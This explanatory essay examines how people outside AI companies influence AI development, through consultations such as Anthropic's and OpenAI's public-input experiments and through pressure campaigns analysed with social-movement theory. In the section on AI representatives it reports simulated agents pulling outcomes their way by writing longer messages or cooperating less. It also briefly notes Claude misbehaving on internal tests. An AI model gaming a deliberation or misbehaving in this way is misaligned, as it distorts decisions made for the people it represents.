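# How the Public Can Influence AI Development With or Without the Support of Developers and Institutions

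## What does it mean for the public to influence AI from outside?

The public influences artificial intelligence (AI) from outside when people who neither build nor govern AI systems act to shape them. A few companies train the most capable models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These developers decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it, and most of the people who live with the results have no say. Some of those people respond to public consultations. Others sue, strike, boycott, march, lobby their representatives or fight planning applications for data centres, which house the computers that run AI.

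Anyone who does these things in the hope of changing AI has a theory of change, whether or not they have written it down. *Developing a Theory of Change* (Gienapp and Hostetter, 2022) uses the term both for beliefs and assumptions about how a change will happen and for the document that sets them out. *What is theory of change?* (Australian Institute of Family Studies) credits the idea to a 1995 work by Weiss and includes the conditions for success in the theory. The assumptions distinguish a theory of change from a wish list, and *TOC Background* (Center for Theory of Change) asks planners to state them in a testable form.

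### From public concern to a changed system

Gienapp and Hostetter join each step of a theory to the next with the words "so that". Public pressure on AI fits this pattern. People become concerned about AI, so that some of them organise and act, so that a decision-maker stands to lose by carrying on or gain by changing course, so that the decision-maker decides differently, so that a company trains, tests or deploys an AI system differently. Any of these four links can fail even if the other three hold.

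The link from concern to action assumes that worried people will act together. Polls from 2023 and 2024 found that 77% of Americans had little or no trust in businesses and government to use AI responsibly, according to *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 essay. Its writer also complained that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington. Joseph Miller leads the British branch of PauseAI, a volunteer movement that campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI. In *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), he writes that concern "does not automatically translate into well-coordinated action".

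Action then has to affect a lever, meaning something specific that the decision-maker needs or fears losing, such as customers, staff, permits or votes. A lot of action doesn't do this. Michael Trazzi, who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a one-day protest is not how you pressure a company.

Pressure that hurts its target works only if resisting would hurt the target more than giving way, and if the person under pressure has the power to give way. Competition makes the first condition hard to meet in AI, since a developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival.

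The last link, from a changed decision to a changed system, is the easiest to forget. Tyler Johnston, in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, warns that campaigners can accidentally reward companies for looking better rather than being better. When the decision is a new law, the last link depends on somebody being able to enforce it, and Tech Policy Press, in *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance*, calls enforceability in AI precarious.

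One small case illustrates most of the chain. In August 2025, PauseAI UK published an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The only evidence that the letter led to this is the order of events, which Miller points to, and Google may have intended to give access anyway. Miller also reports no change to the model as a result of the testing, so even if the letter did lead to early access, the case does not show that it affected the model itself.

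Campaigns don't always move along this chain in a straight line. Gienapp and Hostetter caution that progress often goes one step forward and two back, and that holding off a threat can count as progress. A concession may bring in recruits, and a defeat may make people angrier. The chain is still useful because it shows where to look for the problem when a campaign seems to be going well but hasn't changed AI.

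### Two routes, and two kinds of independence

People outside the industry can try to influence AI through formal participation or outside pressure. In formal participation, a developer or government asks for the public's views and is free to use or ignore them. *AI Literacy* (2026) gives the example of the consultation on the European Union's AI Act, which drew over 400 responses from civil society organisations, academic institutions and affected communities. Outside pressure is uninvited action that changes the consequences of a decision for the person making it.

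Supporters of public influence claim that the public can affect AI development through either consultation or pressure. The two routes differ in why a decision-maker responds. Consultation offers the decision-maker a benefit, perhaps better information or a decision that others will accept, and the public's input matters only if the decision-maker wants that benefit. Pressure can work even when the decision-maker's goals stay the same, because it changes the consequences of pursuing them. If the claim is right, the public can still use pressure to influence a developer that refuses to consult anyone.

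The routes also overlap. In Pennsylvania, a public-sector union, SEIU Local 668, negotiated an agreement with the governor that set up a worker board to oversee generative AI tools in state services. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation critical of the industry, presents the case as a model. Workers gained this formal means of participation through a union that could bargain for it. Access that exists only on paper gives people less influence. In *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025), almost all of the twelve decision-makers who answered a questionnaire said that stakeholders could contact them, but few dealt regularly with interest groups outside their own institution.

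Influencing AI without the support of developers is different from influencing it without the support of institutions. The first is fairly common. AI Now recounts how nurses at Kaiser Permanente, an American hospital group, stopped the rollout of software that underestimated how sick patients were. The nurses needed the hospital to back down, but they didn't need the software's maker to agree to anything.

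Independence from all institutions is much rarer. The nurses had a union, a lawsuit needs a judge, and a council or legislature must declare a moratorium, a temporary official halt on building data centres. Even a march mostly reaches people through the press. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) states that civil society cannot substitute for state accountability, and that it cannot do its own work without resources, information and institutional channels for influence. The few methods that need no institution are chiefly refusing to buy, refusing to work, and changing what developers' friends and colleagues think of them.

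Campaigners whom a national government ignores can still try a state, a city or a court. But even a supportive institution can depend on the developers. AI Now gives the example of the US National AI Research Resource, a scheme to give researchers public computing power, which grew out of a 2021 warning about consolidation in the industry. The pilot, which opened in January 2024, gave more than three hundred researchers access to data and computing, but it relied on industry donations, including $24 million of computing from the chip designer Nvidia and $1 million of credits from OpenAI.

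### Working from the inside and from the outside

An inside strategy seeks influence by working in companies and governments or by advising them. In 2023 Holly Elmore, now executive director of PauseAI US, described AI campaigning as a spectrum from this "inside game" to an "outside game" of external pressure. A safety job at a developer belongs toward the inside end and a street protest toward the outside end. She complained that people worried about AI had used only inside strategies. They had started when the public regarded the danger as science fiction and only quiet expert work could be taken seriously.

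Elmore took the spectrum from animal advocacy, along with her account of how its two halves help each other. The Humane League, a charity that negotiates welfare pledges with food companies, also holds protests, while more radical groups such as Direct Action Everywhere might break into a farm at night and film the animals. Companies sign The Humane League's pledges partly because dealing with the more radical groups would be worse. Applied to AI, the argument is that external pressure would lead developers to ask independent testers to examine their models, whereas testers now worry about losing access. A demand for a complete halt also makes a demand for licensing sound reasonable.

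Help also goes in the other direction. Protesters can say what they want a law to achieve, but someone with expertise has to draft it. Employees can tell governments or the public things that outsiders don't know. Wehner (2025), in *15 Levers to Influence Frontier AI Companies*, adds that safety-minded employees can cite outside pressure when they argue for change.

The record of inside work gives this argument some support. Transformer credits insiders with helping to bring about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's institute for testing models and the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act. President Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". Gains that depend on officials' goodwill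 can be lost when those officials leave. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 Transformer article, therefore suggests that a broader base of support may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals.

Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer on AI policy, thinks the two halves are more likely to damage each other. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he criticises the plan to make AI safety matter more to people when they vote or act, and then to organise them into a constituency that presses policymakers. He expects such a movement to adopt simplistic messages and unworkable proposals, and to tie serious organisations to protesters whom officials regard as cranks. Elmore answers that, in her experience, radical vegans seem to make it easier for "the reasonable ones" to get a hearing. Her example comes from a different industry, where customers can see the cages, so it is weak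 evidence about AI. She also concedes that if one party adopted the cause, the other party's voters might turn against it overnight.

### Three published versions

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for a global halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. It proposes two ways to get there. One is a treaty that a few countries start and others join, as happened with blinding laser weapons and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The other is a stoppage in the supply chain, where Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used for training, TSMC manufactures them and ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs. PauseAI therefore targets politicians and those three companies more than the developers, whom it regards as trapped in a race. It assumes that most experts and most of the public already agree and lack only urgency, which is a lot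 to assume because agreeing with a pollster takes no effort.

Miller's British version takes that problem more seriously. He expects most of the persuading to come from other groups and from AI itself, as each advance worries more people, and he sees PauseAI UK's job as turning that worry into organised pressure. He sketches two futures. In one, 10,000 dedicated volunteers lobby every member of parliament as tenaciously as the American sugar industry lobbies Congress. In the other, protests double in size every seven months until an AI disaster brings a million people to Westminster and the prime minister opens treaty negotiations.

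A commenter on Miller's post roughly estimated the odds of the second future, giving a 50% chance that the doubling continues, a 10% chance that a disaster makes the crowd large enough and a 10% chance that the government then acts. Multiplied together, these give 0.5%, without accounting for whether the march would have happened without PauseAI or whether Britain could persuade other countries to follow. The inputs are guesses, but any theory that requires this many steps becomes less likely with each one, although a movement that pursues several paths at once has more than one chance to succeed.

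AI Now begins somewhere else, with wages, prices, electricity bills and public services. Its 2025 roadmap describes "a fight about power, not progress" and sets out five strategies:

- campaign on the ways the industry harms ordinary people's interests
- organise workers
- pass "zero-trust" rules, which put the burden on companies to prove that their systems work and do no harm
- connect separate fields of advocacy, such as privacy and competition law
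- promote public-interest innovation that does not have AI at its centre

The targets are mostly employers, state and local governments, and regulators. AI Now prefers outright bans, such as one on using AI to deny health insurance claims, because audits tend to leave companies in control of the evidence. It assumes that people mobilise over harms they can feel, and regards talk of human extinction as remote from their lives. Miller, by contrast, sees concern about job losses as a step toward concern about extinction. AI Now acknowledges that a weakness in its plan is that union membership in the technology sector is negligible and nobody has seriously tried to organise the sector at scale.

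The two groups even disagree about what counts as changing an AI system. For PauseAI, it means that nobody trains a more powerful model, while for AI Now it often means that an employer or agency may no longer use an existing kind of system in a certain way. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Consolidation of Power, and (Resisting) the Political Order*, Salzano, Johnston and colleagues sorted 53 nonprofits by whether they locate AI's problems in the technology, in government policy or in public opinion. They put AI Now under policy and groups that want development stopped under technology. The technology category fits PauseAI badly, because PauseAI tries to stop development through governments.

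Wehner's list of 15 levers has a narrower purpose. He wants safer AI, takes the developers as his only target, and leaves out intermediate steps such as shaping public opinion, so his list covers roughly the second half of the chain. He assumes that companies will go on leading AI development and that most efforts to make AI safer have to move at least one of these levers. He spent a day on the list and does not rank the levers by effectiveness. Sorted by who can use them, they look like this:

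| Who can use the lever | Levers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | Regulate developers (as voters and advocates); sue them (if harmed); buy from them or refuse to; spread ideas that reach them; set social expectations for them |
| Insiders and specialists | Join them; build tools for them; collaborate with them; convince them with evidence; set standards for them; change who is available for them to hire |
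| Investors, suppliers and other firms | Invest in them; sell to them; compete with them; insure them |

The line between outside and inside influence is not sharp. Anyone can write to a developer with an argument, but Wehner notes that evidence has to reach the right people, which favours those with contacts. Of the five levers in the top row, regulation and lawsuits work only through a legislature or a court. Ordinary people can use the other three directly on a developer: purchases, ideas and social expectations. Wehner has reservations about purchases and ideas. He thinks boycotts have seen little use in AI safety, though developers would probably notice a large shift among consumers, and he warns that ideas change once they spread.

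The bottom row has some of the strongest levers, but they are the hardest to obtain. By Wehner's figures, Nvidia and TSMC each have more than 90% of their markets, and by 2025 an investor needed billions of dollars to get a hearing at OpenAI. People without billions can still press those who hold these levers. PauseAI lobbies ASML, for example, and voters could demand that their government attach safety conditions to its defence contracts. But this indirect pressure adds another decision-maker, who has interests of their own.

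## What happens when public input depends on the developer's consent?

A developer that consults the public decides whom to ask, what to ask them and what to do with the answers. The best-documented example is an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology. It concerned the "constitution", a set of principles that Anthropic uses to train its chatbot Claude. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution, and *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's account of the experiment, acknowledges that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing the model's values.

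### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which the company's tools could not track. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, people were confused and submitted off-topic statements. The filter made the results more usable but left out people who may be affected by AI but had not followed the news about it.

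*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 example statements to show what a suitable rule looked like. Each participant then had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before proposing one. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

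Moderators at the Collective Intelligence Project then cut the statements to 275. They removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or technically infeasible, and those about the product's capabilities rather than its values. The removed statements included a demand that the AI report illegal activity and a proposal to bar people with a criminal record from using it. Participants could therefore influence how the chatbot answered but not who could use it, and nobody asked them whether Anthropic should build or release it.

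To choose among the remaining statements, the organisers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, one of them nearly twice as large as the other. For each statement it estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplied the two:

consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

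A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. Even if one group agreed unanimously, a statement needed support from about 72% of the other. The organisers set the cut-off by taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, because they thought training was more likely to work with a document of similar length.

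*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis that finds the experiment promising, cautions that it involves "a kind of rule by the majority". This is only partly right, since the smaller group could block anything it disliked, but a minority too small or scattered to form its own opinion group had no such protection. The method found rules that most people could accept, but it left the harder conflicts unresolved because it discarded the statements on which the groups disagreed most, such as those on whether the AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty.

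Finally, the organisers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, uses a model to judge which of two answers better fits a principle, then trains the chatbot on those judgements. The researchers trained two small models this way, one on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

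About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it did as well on tests of language and mathematics and showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test of social stereotypes. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. It was also more likely to decline political questions. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. On harmlessness, Huang and colleagues report a small, barely statistically significant advantage for Anthropic's version, but the company's earlier account reported no significant difference.

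These results show that public input can change a model without making it noticeably worse. But none of the tests directly measured how well either model followed its constitution, so we can't tell from them whether the publicly trained model followed the public's principles. Anthropic also used the same training prompts for both models, which it calls "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts.

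The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's actual product. In 2024, the company added a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited this research. In January 2026, it replaced its list of principles with a much longer document that explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic reports that it sought feedback from external experts and from earlier versions of Claude, but mentions no public process. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) counted fifteen external reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy.

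In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore concludes that Anthropic has proved public input can work and lacks only "the will to use it". If a developer is unwilling, outsiders cannot easily do the work themselves. The organisers of Anthropic's experiment with public input doubted they could have trained the models without working closely with the people who developed the training method.

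### OpenAI's grants and what followed

OpenAI began by paying outside teams to design ways to consult the public. Through Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme it announced in May 2023, it chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000. Their prototypes included new ways to deliberate by video and a platform where crowds could audit AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that one team, Collective Dialogues, worked with Americans on guidelines for chatbots, including how to handle questions about vaccines. Every guideline had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

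Many teams also found that public opinion changed frequently, sometimes from one day to the next, which makes a single consultation less reliable. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which made them more supportive of how the models behaved.

OpenAI promised to form a "Collective Alignment" team that would build a system for bringing public input into its models. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported early pilot studies with about 1,000 people. The Model Spec is the company's document on how its models should behave. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) described a further exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Without having to read the Model Spec, participants ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts, and an AI model ranked the same answers according to the document.

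People agreed with the ranking model about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because some of the agreement may have come from the model's earlier training on human preference data rather than from the Model Spec.

The company adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of "principle or feasibility". It did not check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant. Participants also had less influence over rules near the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy, which take priority over the rest, because the company was less likely to change them.

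Landemore, who advised the original grants programme, complains that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. This is a little harsh, since the company later changed its rules, but she has a point about the scale. By June 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users, about a million for each person who took part in the 2025 exercise.

### Why participation stays small inside companies

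Anthropic and OpenAI published their experiments, so they may well favour participation more than the industry as a whole does. Two studies of AI practitioners are less flattering to the industry.

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with nine people working in commercial AI labs and three outside experts, conducted between September 2022 and January 2023. Most supported public participation, but few could describe using it in their own projects. They found it expensive and hard to justify to colleagues, and often nobody in the company was responsible for it. Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned, because it might be commercially valuable or embarrassing. One employee at a large company remembered being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

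The interviewees also struggled to consult people about general-purpose AI. People can comment usefully on a hospital booking system because they can imagine using it, but a model with thousands of possible uses gives them much less to respond to. Groves and colleagues conclude that participants had no decision-making power and little lasting effect on the labs. Twelve interviews cannot establish how common this is, but the sample probably makes participation look more influential than it is, since many interviewees were already interested in it.

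*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares how companies are advised to involve stakeholders with what they do in practice. It draws on 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, a survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten of them. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving outsiders to rebalance decision-making power, but only 11% of the practitioners gave a similar reason for doing it. They were much more likely to want to understand stakeholders' needs or make the product easier to use.

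| Group | Practitioners who said their system affected it | Practitioners who involved it |
|---|---:|---:|
| General public | 28% | 4% |
| Affected people who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |

Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. Most consultation took place late, when people could test a prototype but could no longer question its purpose. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or other affected people to decide what a system was for. Eight said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with the company's commercial interests.

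Kallina and colleagues studied AI practitioners in general, mostly men in the UK, so their percentages may not apply to the few companies that train the most capable models, but the pressures they describe probably apply there too. A team can easily use feedback that improves sales, but to use feedback that threatens a product, it has to persuade the managers who want to sell that product.

### Can AI representatives consult more people?

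If consultation is too slow and expensive, AI might make it cheaper. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. In their system, an AI agent interviews a person and then represents them in a discussion with other agents, while another AI drafts a joint policy. People could contribute to many more discussions this way, including ones on technical subjects they have no time to learn.

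The researchers tested the system of AI representatives with 746 Americans, who had to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Each person also tried joining the discussion directly and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. On a ten-point scale, they rated direct discussion 7.6, the AI representatives 6.9 and the single AI 6.1.

In the paper's main result, representatives closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire that people completed after each process. When they compared all three processes at the end, the representatives closed only a little over half the gap. The direct discussion was with four AI agents, so the experiment did not test whether a representative can replace a conversation with other people.

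Agents could also gain influence for reasons unrelated to the merits of their case. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents pulled the final budget further toward their own side when they wrote longer messages or cooperated less. Influence also depended on the underlying model, and agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most. If people learned to exploit this, a consultation could reward those who gave their agents the best instructions.

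The budget was an exercise, and the study did not bind Google DeepMind or anyone else to follow it. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could one day discuss confidential information that companies cannot share with the public. This could make consultations better informed, but the people represented could not check what their agents had seen or how well the agents had argued. Those people would depend on the developer even more than the participants in Anthropic's experiment did.

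Landemore proposes a worldwide consultation run through chatbots, followed by discussions among people and then by citizens' assemblies, to produce a global constitution for AI. No court could enforce it. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite. She expects those who refuse to take part to lose access to joint research or supplies of chips. But governments and companies control the chips and research partnerships, so some of them would have to impose these penalties on the others.

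### Promises that nobody can enforce

Voluntary safety commitments have a similar weakness. A company chooses what to promise and, unless a contract or law binds it, can later decide that the promise is too burdensome. Google DeepMind's dispute with British politicians over Gemini 2.5 Pro arose from a voluntary commitment that no law required the company to keep.

OpenAI's promise to act on public input has fared somewhat better. The company ran the pilots, changed some of its rules, and says it is still investing in collective alignment. But it announced the first changes 19 months after the promise, and it kept the final say over each one.

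A commitment can also fail even when the company tries to honour it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, discusses the US military's use of Claude during strikes on Iran in March 2026. According to the article, Anthropic had resisted the government more forcefully than any major AI company before it, but Claude kept processing targets after a government-wide ban because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove. It argues that legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should decide whether AI may identify bombing targets, and that the answer should not depend on one chief executive's "moral fortitude".

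These cases are too few to show how often companies keep their promises. They are consistent with the argument that input without enforcement fails once acting on it would hurt the business, but they don't seriously test it, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked the public whether to delay a release or give up revenue. Employees provide better evidence. One of Kallina's interviewees identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about the company's reputation. The interviewee said that if bad press was going to affect the numbers, "we'll do a bit".

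That remark also suggests why outside pressure might work when consultation fails, although publicity alone may not be enough. An employee interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought that five years of critical headlines about the technology industry had not affected share prices or revenue.

### The case for cooperating anyway

Defenders of cooperation can reply that it is faster than legislation. Anthropic published its experiment in October 2023 and had put the disability principle into a product by the following spring. A legislature would rarely move that quickly and would struggle to write a law about how a chatbot should respond to a conspiracy theory or a hint of suicidal intent. OpenAI's participants could give their views on such details by ranking actual answers.

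Cooperation can also produce ideas that neither side had at the start. In 2026, Anthropic held discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes one session, with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, about how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Researchers then gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to remind itself of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests, though the researchers don't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to use the tool.

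This is good evidence that outsiders can improve a model, but weaker evidence that the public can influence a developer. Anthropic chose the guests, and it would have its own reasons to adopt an idea that makes Claude safer with few downsides. An invitation to contribute isn't enough for people who want a developer to act against its interests.

The law could require developers to seek public input. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, only 28% of practitioners involved stakeholders to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked it as their second most important reason. Kallina and colleagues propose requiring companies to complete an impact assessment before development begins and to report how they agreed on the system's purpose with the people it will affect. Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed pointed to a precedent in American medicine, where the regulator requires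 patient involvement in developing medical devices. Another interviewee expected companies to look for ways around any such rule.

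## Why would a company or a politician give way to outsiders?

Consultation gives outsiders a say in the decisions a developer is willing to share. To influence its other decisions, outsiders have to make the developer worse off for ignoring them. The economist Albert Hirschman described two basic ways to do this in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, as when a customer switches to a competitor or an employee resigns. Voice means trying to change the organisation by complaining, petitioning or protesting.

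Exit and voice can reinforce each other, because managers have more reason to listen to someone who could leave. But exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which gave poor service even though lorries competed for their freight. The customers who cared most about service had switched to lorries and stopped complaining, and public money covered the lost revenue. An AI developer with patient investors could end up in a similar position if its most safety-conscious staff and customers left.

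Hirschman also pointed out that nobody can fully exit from some goods and harms. Parents who move a child to a private school still live among people educated in public schools. Similarly, someone who cancels a chatbot subscription can still lose a job to AI. Leaving doesn't protect people from harms like this, so it is useful mainly for putting pressure on the company.

### Campaigns that bypass government

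David Baron, a political economist at Stanford, calls this kind of pressure on companies "private politics". *Private Politics* (Baron, 2003) defines it as conflict and its resolution without reliance on law or government. Before the Sydney Olympics in 2000, for example, Greenpeace wanted Coca-Cola to stop using a group of greenhouse gases in its drinks machines. Instead of lobbying the Australian government, it made a poster of Coke's polar bears on melting ice and asked people to stick it on the machines (Baron, 2003, *Going Head to Head*). Coca-Cola promised to stop using the gases in refrigeration by the 2004 Olympics.

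Campaigners can also put pressure on a company through its customers. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) describes how the Rainforest Action Network tried to stop the timber company Boise Cascade from logging old-growth forests. Few people buy directly from a timber company, so the network targeted retailers with well-known brands, including Home Depot and Lowe's. Lowe's agreed to the network's demands before it ran any of the advertisements it had prepared. Boise Cascade, which now stood to lose part of its market, agreed too.

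Campaigners often single out one company even when they want to change a whole industry, because a boycott of one brand is easier to join. Most motorists, for example, can easily switch petrol brands but can't do without petrol. Competitors may then change their own practices to avoid becoming the next target. King (2011) expects disruption to matter more in campaigns against companies than in campaigns against the state, because companies concentrate decisions in a few senior managers.

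These cases make private politics look easier than it is. Baron suspects that most boycotts fail and that people remember the successes, and studies have found conflicting effects on share prices. In 1982, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson threatened to boycott the brewer Anheuser-Busch unless it gave more business to black-owned firms. The company already had a fairly good record on minority employment, and it sent an executive to hold press conferences in the cities where Jackson was speaking. Jackson never got his agreement, and after meeting the chairman he blamed his earlier criticism on "a failure of communication". But a list of campaigns can also make pressure look weaker than it is, because it leaves out companies that changed early to avoid becoming targets.

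### Disruption costs and concession costs

Luders (2010), in *The Logic of Social Movement Outcomes*, asks why the targets of social movements give in. His answer, which he developed from the American civil rights movement, compares two costs. The disruption cost is what the target loses because of the movement's actions, and the concession cost is what it loses by doing what the movement asks. How to measure them depends on the target, since a shop worries about sales and a politician worries about votes. Combining high and low values of the two costs gives four types of target:

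| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: holds out |
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodator: gives in | Vacillator: alternates between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

The theory distinguishes what people prefer from what they stand to lose. *The Calculus of Compromise* (Luders, 2010) argues that most white southerners preferred segregation but few gained much from it, so in most places they didn't organise for long to defend it, and local movements could win concessions despite hostile public opinion. By the same reasoning, a developer whose staff sympathise with AI campaigners may still refuse a demand if it stands to lose a lot by agreeing.

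*Vacillators or Resisters?* (Turner and De Fazio) uses cabinet minutes and letters to test the theory on events in Northern Ireland in 1968. Civil rights marchers wanted fair housing and equal votes in local elections. The British prime minister threatened to cut the Northern Irish government's funding if it did nothing about the vote, while loyalists threatened a backlash if it gave way. The government stood to lose a lot whether it gave way or not, and it vacillated, as the theory predicts. It banned marches in Derry and then announced reforms that left out universal suffrage.

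But William Craig, the minister responsible for the police, didn't fit the theory. He faced similar pressures and kept resisting, even though he lost his job for it. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the theory should include ideology and emotion, although they concede that Craig may have been seeking power outside the government. An AI executive who believes the world will be safer if their company builds advanced AI first might also hold out, even when resisting would hurt the company more than giving in.

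Baron and Diermeier express a similar comparison mathematically and add a reward for giving in. In their model, a target that is open to persuasion concedes if:

profit after conceding + reward ≥ current profit − harm from the campaign

The harm a campaign can do and the reward it can offer must together at least equal the profit that the target would give up. The reward might be public praise or a promise to leave the company alone. A campaign can therefore succeed with less harm if it offers something the company wants.

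### A worked example with invented numbers

The following rule is a simplified illustration: a target yields when its expected disruption cost exceeds its concession cost.

Suppose a developer thinks a campaign has a 40% chance of catching on. If it does, the developer will lose $50 million through cancelled subscriptions, staff departures and management time. The expected disruption cost is 0.4 × $50 million = $20 million.

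The campaigners first ask the developer to publish a safety report on its next model. The report would cost the developer $2 million in staff time and embarrassment, so it agrees. The campaigners then ask it to delay the model by three months, which would cost it $150 million in sales. The developer refuses, and would keep refusing unless the campaign became more than seven times as costly to it.

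If a rival releases its own model on time, the delay would let it take customers worth another $200 million, raising the concession cost to $350 million. The rival would add little to the cost of the safety report, because few customers would leave over it.

Finally, suppose a law requires both companies to wait three months and fines violators $300 million. If both obey, the rival gains nothing, so the concession cost falls back to $150 million. If the developer thinks it has a 90% chance of being fined for not waiting, the expected fine is $270 million, which brings its total disruption cost to $290 million. It complies because that is more than the concession cost.

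| Demand and conditions | Expected disruption cost | Concession cost | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Publish a safety report | $20m | $2m | Yields |
| Delay, with no rival | $20m | $150m | Refuses |
| Delay, while a rival carries on | $20m | $350m | Refuses |
| Delay, under a law that binds both, with a 90% chance of a fine | $290m | $150m | Complies |
| Delay, under the same law, with a 30% chance of a fine | $110m | $150m | Refuses |
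| Delay, under a law that binds only this developer, with a 90% chance of a fine | $290m | $350m | Refuses and risks the fine |

The law penalises the developer for going ahead and stops the rival from profiting when the developer waits. With these numbers, it needs to do both. A strict national law could still fail if the rival were in another country, and a law that covered everyone could fail if nobody expected fines.

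A company that has conceded may want its competitors to face the same restrictions. After Citigroup gave in to the Rainforest Action Network over its financing of environmentally damaging projects, its chief executive offered to phone the network's next two targets, Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, and urge them to do the same.

The example treats each demand separately, but a real executive would wonder what the campaigners will ask for next. In Baron and Diermeier's model, campaigners demand more from companies that are more likely to give in, and more from companies whose practices are already better. For example, after the oil company BP presented itself as environmentally friendly, Greenpeace used that image to press it over drilling in Alaska. A developer might refuse the $2 million report because it expects the $150 million demand to follow. The campaigners could reassure it by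 promising not to ask for more, but only if it had reason to believe them.

The prospect of a law also changes why companies make voluntary concessions. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad model a company, activists and a regulator. Without a regulator, activists keep up a boycott hoping that the company will regulate itself. If there is a regulator, the company regulates itself to head off public regulation, and activists boycott to make that regulation more likely. A developer's voluntary safety report could therefore satisfy campaigners who wanted a report while making the law that others wanted less likely.

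### When do politicians listen?

A politician weighs different losses, such as votes, donations and the support of colleagues. How many votes a decision loses depends on whether voters are paying attention. This is the central argument of *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), in which the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compares the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan.

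In quiet politics, an issue has low salience, meaning it matters little to people when they vote. Politicians gain little by mastering it, so they tend to defer to business managers, who know the subject and have lobbyists to explain it, and business usually gets what it wants. In noisy politics, voters care about the issue and politicians may lose votes by ignoring them, so expertise and private access count for less. Business can still win, but it has to compete for public support.

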